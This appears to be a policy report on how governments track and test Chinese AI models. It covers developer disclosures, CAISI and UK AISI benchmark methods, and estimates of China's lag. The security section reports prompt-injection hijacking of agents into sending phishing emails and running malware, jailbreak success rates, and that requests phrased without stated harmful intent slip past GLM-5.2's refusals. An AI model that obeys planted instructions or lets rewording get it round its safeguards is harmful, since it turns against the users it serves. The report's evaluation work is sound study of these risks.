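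In January, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, which was more than three times too high. It didn't know how many answers the model wrote at each training step, so it assumed the same settings as an earlier DeepSeek paper, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. The revised paper gives 32 questions with 16 answers each, so Epoch's assumed number of answers was 128 times too high. Its cost estimate was off by much less, presumably because other assumptions, such as how efficiently the chips ran, were wrong in the other direction. An outside estimate can be roughly right even when an important input is badly wrong, so a government shouldn't treat one good estimate as proof that the method is sound.

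DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, another Nvidia chip, and had used them for experiments with a smaller model before training R1. The United States banned sales of A100s to China in October 2022, but a company could have bought them lawfully before then. The $294,000 covers only H800 time, so it excludes these experiments.

The reviewers also pressed DeepSeek on distillation, since OpenAI staff reportedly suspected that R1 had learned from their models' outputs. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI models. It said V3's pre-training data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that although some of these contained many answers written by OpenAI models, it had not included those answers on purpose. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".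 Tunstall couldn't be completely sure, but thought DeepSeek's method was good enough not to need OpenAI's outputs.

Nobody outside the company can settle the matter without the data. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek doesn't make clear whether it collected material such as the e-books itself or used existing public datasets. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic objects that the data disclosure is opaque and the study is difficult to reproduce. Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, was more generous, saying in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". Both views are fair, since DeepSeek was open about its method but not its data.

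### Moonshot's claim about hacking

Moonshot disclosed much less when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, announcing it in a post on its Kimi blog rather than in a technical report. Moonshot described the model as a version of Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", but didn't say how much larger. Without GPU-hours or token counts, outsiders can't repeat the checks that were possible for V3.

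Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both before releasing the weights.

It then measured the effect with an in-house test. The model received a program's source code, a compiled copy and a hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained on the security material succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0 percent for the released model.

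Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, since few developers publish one like it. But outsiders have neither the test nor the version that scored 90.5 percent. Moonshot promised to publish the released model's weights by November 4. A British or American tester could then measure how well that model hacks, but not how much hacking ability Moonshot removed.

"Reduced" is also easy to misread. The released model is worse at hacking than a version that nobody outside Moonshot has seen, but considerably better than Kimi K3, which was already public. Its release therefore increased the danger from downloadable Chinese models, though an official who read only the headline claim might think the danger had fallen. Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro adds nothing new to what attackers can do because it is still behind closed models that have been on sale for at least three months, but that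 argument also depends on the in-house test.

### Is disclosure growing or shrinking?

Chinese companies' disclosures are uneven. DeepSeek disclosed more as 2025 went on, first about its hardware in May and then about R1's costs and data in September. Moonshot published a full technical report on Kimi K3 in 2026. The model card on Hugging Face links to the report and names the new design features, including two changes to how the model handles attention and passes information between layers. But NVIDIA, which offers K3 to its own customers, notes that the card doesn't disclose the pre-training datasets or how Moonshot collected them.

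K3.1 Pro's launch post may be less of a step back in disclosure than it looks, because K3.1 Pro is an update and the K3 report presumably still describes most of its design. Moonshot could also publish more later. DeepSeek made its fuller disclosures about R1 eight months after releasing the model, when reviewers prompted it to.

Chinese companies still seem fairly open about their methods, and they never disclosed their training data. The worrying change would be if they disclosed less about the computing power they use. DeepSeek reported V3's GPU-hours to the nearest thousand, while Moonshot gave no figure for K3.1 Pro. Two companies are too few to establish a trend, but officials who enforce chip controls would be the first to notice the loss of these figures.

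### Other public sources, and who reads them

A lot of other public material is relevant to the same questions, much of it only in Chinese. Singer and colleagues drew partly on such documents for their account of CnAISDA.

Staffing is among the easiest things to track. DeepSeek's R1 paper lists the contributors by name, shows what each member of the core team worked on, and marks those who have left the company. Luo Fuli, one of those marked as having left, later joined the phone maker Xiaomi. Analysts can use such lists to work out how large a team is, where its members studied and which rivals are hiring them. Job advertisements can give clues about future work. If a developer advertised for engineers to adapt its training software to Huawei's chips, it would probably be planning to train on them.

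The Chinese business press interviews founders and is often first to learn about fundraising and staff departures. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese outlet that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation that November, two months before R1's release. Readers could learn a good deal about DeepSeek's ambitions from the interview, but not how well R1 would perform.

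Official documents reveal more about intentions than capability. Ministries publish plans, draft rules and technical standards, and China's internet regulator publishes lists of the generative AI services that have registered to serve the public. Government and military tenders can show which systems officials want to buy. Patents are less useful because China normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, when the model that used the invention may be several generations old.

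Several organisations translate this material for officials:

- In the United States, the CIA's Open Source Enterprise translates and analyses foreign media. Its predecessor began by monitoring foreign radio in 1941.
- BBC Monitoring does similar work for the British government and paying customers.
- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology publishes free English translations of Chinese policy and technical documents.
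- The Mercator Institute for China Studies, in Berlin, follows Chinese technology policy for a European audience.

Newsletters such as ChinaTalk and ChinAI are often the first to translate an interview or essay. The American government doesn't always share its translations with allies. The CIA's unit sold many of its translations to the public until the end of 2013. An allied government without its own Chinese readers therefore depends on what universities and newsletters choose to translate, though it can at least check their work because the originals are usually public.

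AI models now translate Chinese documents well and cheaply, but judging how far to trust a document is harder. A province may plan a huge computing centre that never opens, and a founder may be addressing investors or Beijing more than the reader. Analysts need to know both Chinese politics and machine learning to recognise such cases, and few people do. Critics have also complained for decades that American intelligence agencies undervalue information that isn't secret.

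Foreign access to Chinese sources is getting worse too. In 2023, CNKI, China's largest database of academic papers, restricted what many foreign subscribers could see, including theses and conference papers. Chinese providers of company records have also limited foreign users' access. Governments can lose access to these sources even if developers publish as much as before, and they can't go back to anything they haven't saved.

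## How do government institutes test Chinese models?

A technical report gives foreign governments only the developer's own scores. Once a model's weights are public, a government can run its own tests. CAISI, the American testing body, has done this with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and has published enough about its method for outsiders to judge which results are reliable.

### Why testers want the weights

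A tester who has a model's weights can run it on secret questions without revealing them to the developer. If CAISI sent a private hacking problem to DeepSeek's servers, DeepSeek could save it and train its next model on it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI therefore downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to the developers' APIs or to other companies that host the models.

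Downloaded weights also stay the same, so an institute can retest them a year later with better tools and know that any change in the score comes from the test.

Large models need a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's parameters alone would fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The downloaded version may also differ from the one most people use, because developers can add filters to their own apps. CAISI warns that tests of the hosted versions might give different results, especially on safeguards.

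Chinese labs sometimes release a model's weights only after announcing it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Until the weights came out, a foreign tester could at best have used the model through Z.ai's own service.

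### CAISI's instructions

CAISI tests Chinese models because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to study frontier models from China and publish the evaluations. When CAISI released its evaluation of three DeepSeek models that September, it listed several related tasks, including a search for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. This is why its reports cover Chinese government talking points as well as mathematics and hacking.

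The organisation began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. Its newest name, which includes "Super Intelligence", presumably follows from President Trump's executive order to rename AI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA.

### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

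CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. It ran the model on H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, using DeepSeek's recommended settings for things like text length and the randomness of answers. It also set the model to think for as long as possible.

A wrong setting can make a good model score badly. To check for this, CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported. A much lower score would most likely have meant a mistake in CAISI's own set-up. But a multiple-choice test could easily miss a fault that affects only longer tasks, such as a server that garbles the model's commands to its tools.

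CAISI then ran nine benchmarks in five domains. The table compares V4's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

| Domain | Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real programs | 81% | 74% |
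| Software | PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Answer olympiad and research questions | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a puzzle | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition problems | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition problems | 96% | 96% |
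| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Solve competition problems | 99% | 96% |

The mathematics tests no longer distinguish between strong models. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

Two of the nine benchmarks are held out, meaning their questions aren't public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, itself. The other is ARC-AGI-2, for which CAISI used a set of questions that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps "semi-private", so a few outside parties may have seen them. V4 did much worse on both than on most of the public tests. It came within five points of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but was 16 points behind on PortBench.

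DeepSeek may have trained V4 on the public questions, but there are more innocent explanations. SWE-Bench Verified has been a standard target for years, so developers have practised that kind of task even if they have never trained on the actual questions. PortBench also tests a different skill. And V4 did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so the difference between public and private questions can't explain all of the results.

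For the longer tasks, CAISI gave each model the same agent, a program that lets a model run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. It also limited how much text a model could use on each task. The limit was one million "weighted tokens" for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. The GLM-5.2 assessment, which used the same limits, defines the unit:

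weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

The two kinds of input differ because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones, but repetition brings its total input to 20 million. It has used 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens, which is still under the limit. Without a common limit, a model could score higher just because the tester let it work for longer.

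### From nine scores to one

To compare models that took different tests, CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. Because the method allows for difficulty, a model doesn't look weaker just because it took harder tests. CAISI uses the simplest version:

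p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

When capability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI knows only which tasks each model solved, so it looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit those results. The V4 evaluation used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

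The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, dividing one's odds by the other's cancels out the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the gap between their capabilities. Under this formula, the stronger model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI reports capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 400 points mean ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points:

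odds ratio = 10^(460 ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are about 14 to 1, so it should succeed about 93 percent of the time. If V4 solves a task only one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61 percent of the time.

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, and the 93 percent figure could be anywhere from 92 to 95. These ranges are fairly narrow, but they account only for statistical error, not for a poor choice of tests.

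The odds ratio of 14 also looks too big next to the table, where scores of 71 and 32 percent on CTF-Archive-Diamond give an odds ratio of only about 5. At least part of the difference arises because a benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither does, which brings their total scores closer together. The ratio of 14 applies to a single task and doesn't mean that one model is "14 times better".

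CAISI converted the score into a lag by looking for an American model of about the same capability. On CAISI's tests, V4 performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated lag by about six months.

CAISI's weighting of the tests also affects the score. CAISI gives each domain equal weight and divides it equally among the domain's benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are alone in their domains, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while each of the three mathematics tests counts for a fifteenth. V4 trailed most on ARC-AGI-2, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, which together make up half the total. If all nine tests had counted equally, those three would have made up a third, and V4 would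 presumably have come out closer to GPT-5.5. CAISI's choice is still defensible, because counting every test equally would give three very similar mathematics tests more weight than the whole hacking domain.

A single score also hides differences between domains. V4 matches the best American models in school mathematics but is far behind them in hacking. For GLM-5.2, CAISI therefore fitted a separate statistical model to the cyber tests, and estimated a shorter lag for hacking than for general ability.

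### From DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.3

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test. Its lead was largest in software and hacking, where it solved over 20 percent more tasks.

Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model up to then. CAISI's scores also show how quickly Chinese models had improved during 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, R1 scored 16.7 percent, R1-0528 scored 35.5 percent, and V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking both scored 40 percent. GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

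CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That description fits the Cybench result but not CVE-Bench, the other hacking test, where Kimi scored 50.5 percent against V3.1's 36.7. On one of the two mathematics tests, Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5. CAISI's summary of a model's performance is therefore best read alongside its numbers.

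By July 2026 CAISI had added ExploitBench, a harder and more realistic hacking test. The model receives a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It must then build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and the score depends on how far the model gets, from crashing the program to taking control of it. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent soon afterwards in a joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI.

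Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench. That was no better than V4 and well below the 60 percent that the older Opus 4.6 scored in the spring.

GLM-5.3 followed within two months. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two models share a base. Z.ai says hacking ability grew faster than it expected and more than doubled on exploitation tests. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, about three weeks after the weights were due, and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on October 30 and also found the model more than twice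 as good as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

GLM-5.3 is an example of how hard Chinese progress can be to predict. Z.ai made it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 while keeping the same base model, and a tester who knew that base model thoroughly could still have failed to foresee how large the improvement would be.

### Security and censorship

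Capability scores don't measure whether a model is safe to use. If an AI agent handles a company's email, for example, a stranger can try to hijack it by sending a message with hidden instructions to forward the staff's passwords. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such malicious instructions. In simulated offices, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

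A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8 percent.

GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. CAISI also used an automated system to invent new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. By then, the 2025 figures were badly out of date as a guide to Chinese models' security.

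Its safeguards against misuse were patchier. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating any harmful intent. The safeguards seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the model is helping to build. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker might get better results by describing the task without a jailbreak or any mention of malicious intent.

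Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and gains from this comparison, but anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can repeat the tests on that model.

CAISI left the models' built-in refusals in place, so its misuse results for open-weight models measure only what someone can achieve through prompting and understate the danger.

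CAISI also checks models for censorship and propaganda. In its 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI also asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same kinds of questions in four languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic.

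A British official who tried the model only in English might therefore think it almost uncensored, while a Chinese-speaking user in London would get quite different answers. The test counts only Chinese talking points, so it can't show whether a model favours anyone else's.

### Objections to the tests

Nobody outside CAISI can repeat PortBench, a test that contributed to CAISI's conclusion that V4 was further behind than DeepSeek's scores suggested. CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description of the test later. That would help, but outsiders still couldn't check the questions for mistakes or for tasks that happen to suit American models, because CAISI can't publish the questions without ruining them.

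Benchmarks besides PortBench support the finding. V4 also trailed on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built but made public, and on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an outside foundation. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own narrow cyber tasks, where the model performed much like Opus 4.6, as it did in CAISI's tests.

American companies could also have seen the private questions during testing. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it sends the questions to outside companies only when it tests American models. CAISI presumably has terms that stop anyone from keeping the questions, but a sceptical Chinese developer could fairly object that only American companies had the chance to see them.

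CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. This is good practice, and it rules out picking tests because Chinese models failed them, but CAISI can still be selective in how it presents the results. One chart compares benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, where V4 looks level with American models, with benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags". The chart leaves out CAISI's mathematics tests, on which V4 roughly drew level and which would have weakened the contrast.

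The test suite also changes between evaluations. CAISI tested V4 in five domains but GLM-5.2 in four, dropping abstract reasoning, including ARC-AGI-2, without explaining why. ARC-AGI-2 was one of V4's weakest tests and carried a fifth of the weight. The drop from an eight-month lag for V4 to a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 may therefore be partly due to the change in tests, and it would be unwise to treat it as a clean measure of Chinese progress.

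Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, may be the more serious problem. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent higher on CAISI's mathematics questions when CAISI used a format that Z.ai recommends. A few lines of instructions made that difference on school mathematics, so the choice of agent could easily matter more on a long hacking task. CAISI uses a simple general-purpose agent, and acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent and token limits.

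CAISI replies that it gives every model the same agent and the same limits. That makes the comparison more even, but a model whose developer trained it with a different agent may still be at a disadvantage. Equal limits also don't show what a model can do at its best. DeepSeek lists V4 at $3.48 per million output tokens, so CAISI's limit allowed only a few dollars' worth of work on each hacking puzzle. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would spend far more on a target it cared about, so defenders should treat the scores as a minimum.

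When CAISI compared capabilities for its GLM-5.2 assessment, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which favours these American models. This is the right way to compare the countries' technology, but it is less helpful for judging what capabilities an ordinary attacker can get, since the public versions have the safeguards on.

CAISI's cost comparison for V4 is narrower than its headline suggests. CAISI found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. It compared V4 with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because the others were either much weaker or much more expensive per token. It left out PortBench, because its cost method couldn't handle that test's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, because of a technical problem. It also counted only tasks that both models solved,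 which excluded the money each model spent on tasks it failed.

Whether DeepSeek's V4 costs less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini depends heavily on the kind of work. DeepSeek charges $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. It charges less than OpenAI for output, and a fifth as much for input that the system has recently read and stored. V4 would therefore cost about twice as much for answering a short question about a long new document, but less for an agent that keeps rereading the same files. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights themselves pays only for chips and electricity.

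A government that wants to win the AI race may not be a fair judge of Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Commerce Department's job includes promoting American companies, and his remarks sounded like promotion, which made CAISI look less impartial.

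The evaluations themselves are more even-handed. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was usually cheaper than the American model it was compared with. It also credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking attempts and Kimi K2 Thinking with being relatively uncensored in English.

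It is less certain that this will last. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science and cyber chiefs. The testers could keep running the same benchmarks in the same way, but the decision whether to publish a result would be made closer to the people it might embarrass.

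## Why do estimates of China's lag differ?

In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Officials looking for other estimates found several over the rest of the year, most of them lower. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI had put the average gap in general ability since January at four months. In October its researchers Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry estimated the gap in hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On December 3 the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93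 days behind.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reports the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage rather than in months. In March the best American model scored 2.7 percent higher than the best Chinese one on a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The percentage means little, because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. The top models score around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and a model with a 40-point lead wins about 56 percent of the votes. These votes don't show how the two models would compare on a hard technical task.

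| Who | When (2026) | Models | Skill | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | March | Best Chinese and best American | Answering users | Votes | 2.7 percent, no months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five domains | Nine tests, two of them held out | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Open and closed | General | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and closed models | Hacking | Its own tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
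| Barry and Lee | October | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models on public sale | General | Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis | 3 months |

Most of these figures could be right at once, since the testers measured different things.

### UK AISI's hacking study

The July study was UK AISI's first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, finding software flaws and attacking websites. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

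At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

UK AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 on average got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier for hacking. So "four to seven months" is a fair summary for GLM-5.2 but a low estimate for V4 Pro, whose lag on this test must have been at least seven months. The newest closed models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly finished the attack, according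 to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a completed attack wouldn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

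The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help where success depends partly on luck, but not on a step that V4 Pro can't do at all. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On those that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

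UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers asked again, so refusals hardly affected the scores. The older figure of six to ten months is harder to assess because it comes from internal tests that the institute hasn't published in detail.

### The choice of tests

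Several testers examined these two models, so their results show how much the choice of tests matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also charts estimates from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score.

| Tests | V4 Pro's lag in months | GLM-5.2's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report | About 2 | – |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
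| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| CAISI's hacking tests | – | 4 |
| UK AISI's network attack | At least 7 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI's tests in all domains | 8 | 6 |

Estimates of the lag for the same model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, range from two to eight months. Testers also disagree about which model was closer to the frontier. V4 Pro was closer than GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index but further behind on both institutes' tests.

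The blogger scaling01 (2026) partly explains the difference in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Agent work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, and developers can train models heavily on these skills because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines benchmarks differently, in a way similar to CAISI's, and adjusts for how hard each one is. When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 put it about 1.5 months behind on the Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never caught up on Epoch's.

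The same problem skewed a June forecast. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that the gap between open and closed models would disappear around December 3, 2026. Dborin, who founded an AI company, didn't believe this result and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks. The average gap on those was flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on another Artificial Analysis index.

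Held-out tests usually give a longer lag. V4 Pro had one of its weakest results on CAISI's private programming test, and Kimi K3 was also weak on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI mostly keeps private. According to scaling01, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on that test. But K3 beat Opus 4.8, a model only seven weeks older, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. Moonshot may have trained K3 for public tests, or K3 may just be weaker at mathematics. The FrontierMath comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI commissioned the test and has access to many of the questions.

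### The skill tested

Any overall figure for China's lag is an average across tasks, so it depends on which tasks are included. At launch, Kimi K3 ranked first in users' votes on web page design and tied with the best American model at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about flat-pack furniture on which open-weight models trail by about seven months.

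Estimates of the lag can differ even within hacking, because the term covers a range of abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In September, Amodei's staff compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 only a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

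This looks much shorter than the six to seven months that Barry and Lee found for the same model, but Fasano and colleagues asked whether GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, while Epoch compared scores across a range of tests. Two models can both build a working attack without being equally good at it.

### How hard the testers try

The way testers elicit a model's abilities can change its score by more than China's whole lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measured each model by the length of hacking task, in hours of expert work, that it could complete half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 3.1 hours. Rerunning its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens raised that to 10.5 hours.

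For models since 2024, this length had doubled every 5.7 months. The bigger budget was therefore worth:

log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 1.76 × 5.7 ≈ 10 months of progress

The same study estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. A tester who gave the larger budget to only one of the two models could have eliminated that lag or nearly tripled it, depending on which model got it.

Equal token budgets remove the worst of the problem, but some models may make better use of extra tokens. UK AISI tested this by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and running its full set of 96 tasks. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models as before, so the budget probably doesn't explain their lag on short tasks.

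### Release dates and unreleased models

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, published the weights on November 4, and still led open-weight developers on December 3. The lag is therefore 52 days if measured to the launch, 64 days to the release of the weights, or 93 days to December 3. Raschka gives the last two figures and explains the difference, but headlines usually include only one.

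GLM-5.3's release date is similarly ambiguous. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported the launch while Z.ai was still withholding the weights. The launch is the relevant date for customers, but defenders worried about attackers removing the model's safeguards should measure the lag from the release of its weights.

None of these dates is when a developer finished the model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, six weeks before the company announced it, and the public couldn't buy it even then. If outsiders knew how long each developer had held its model back, they could correct for it:

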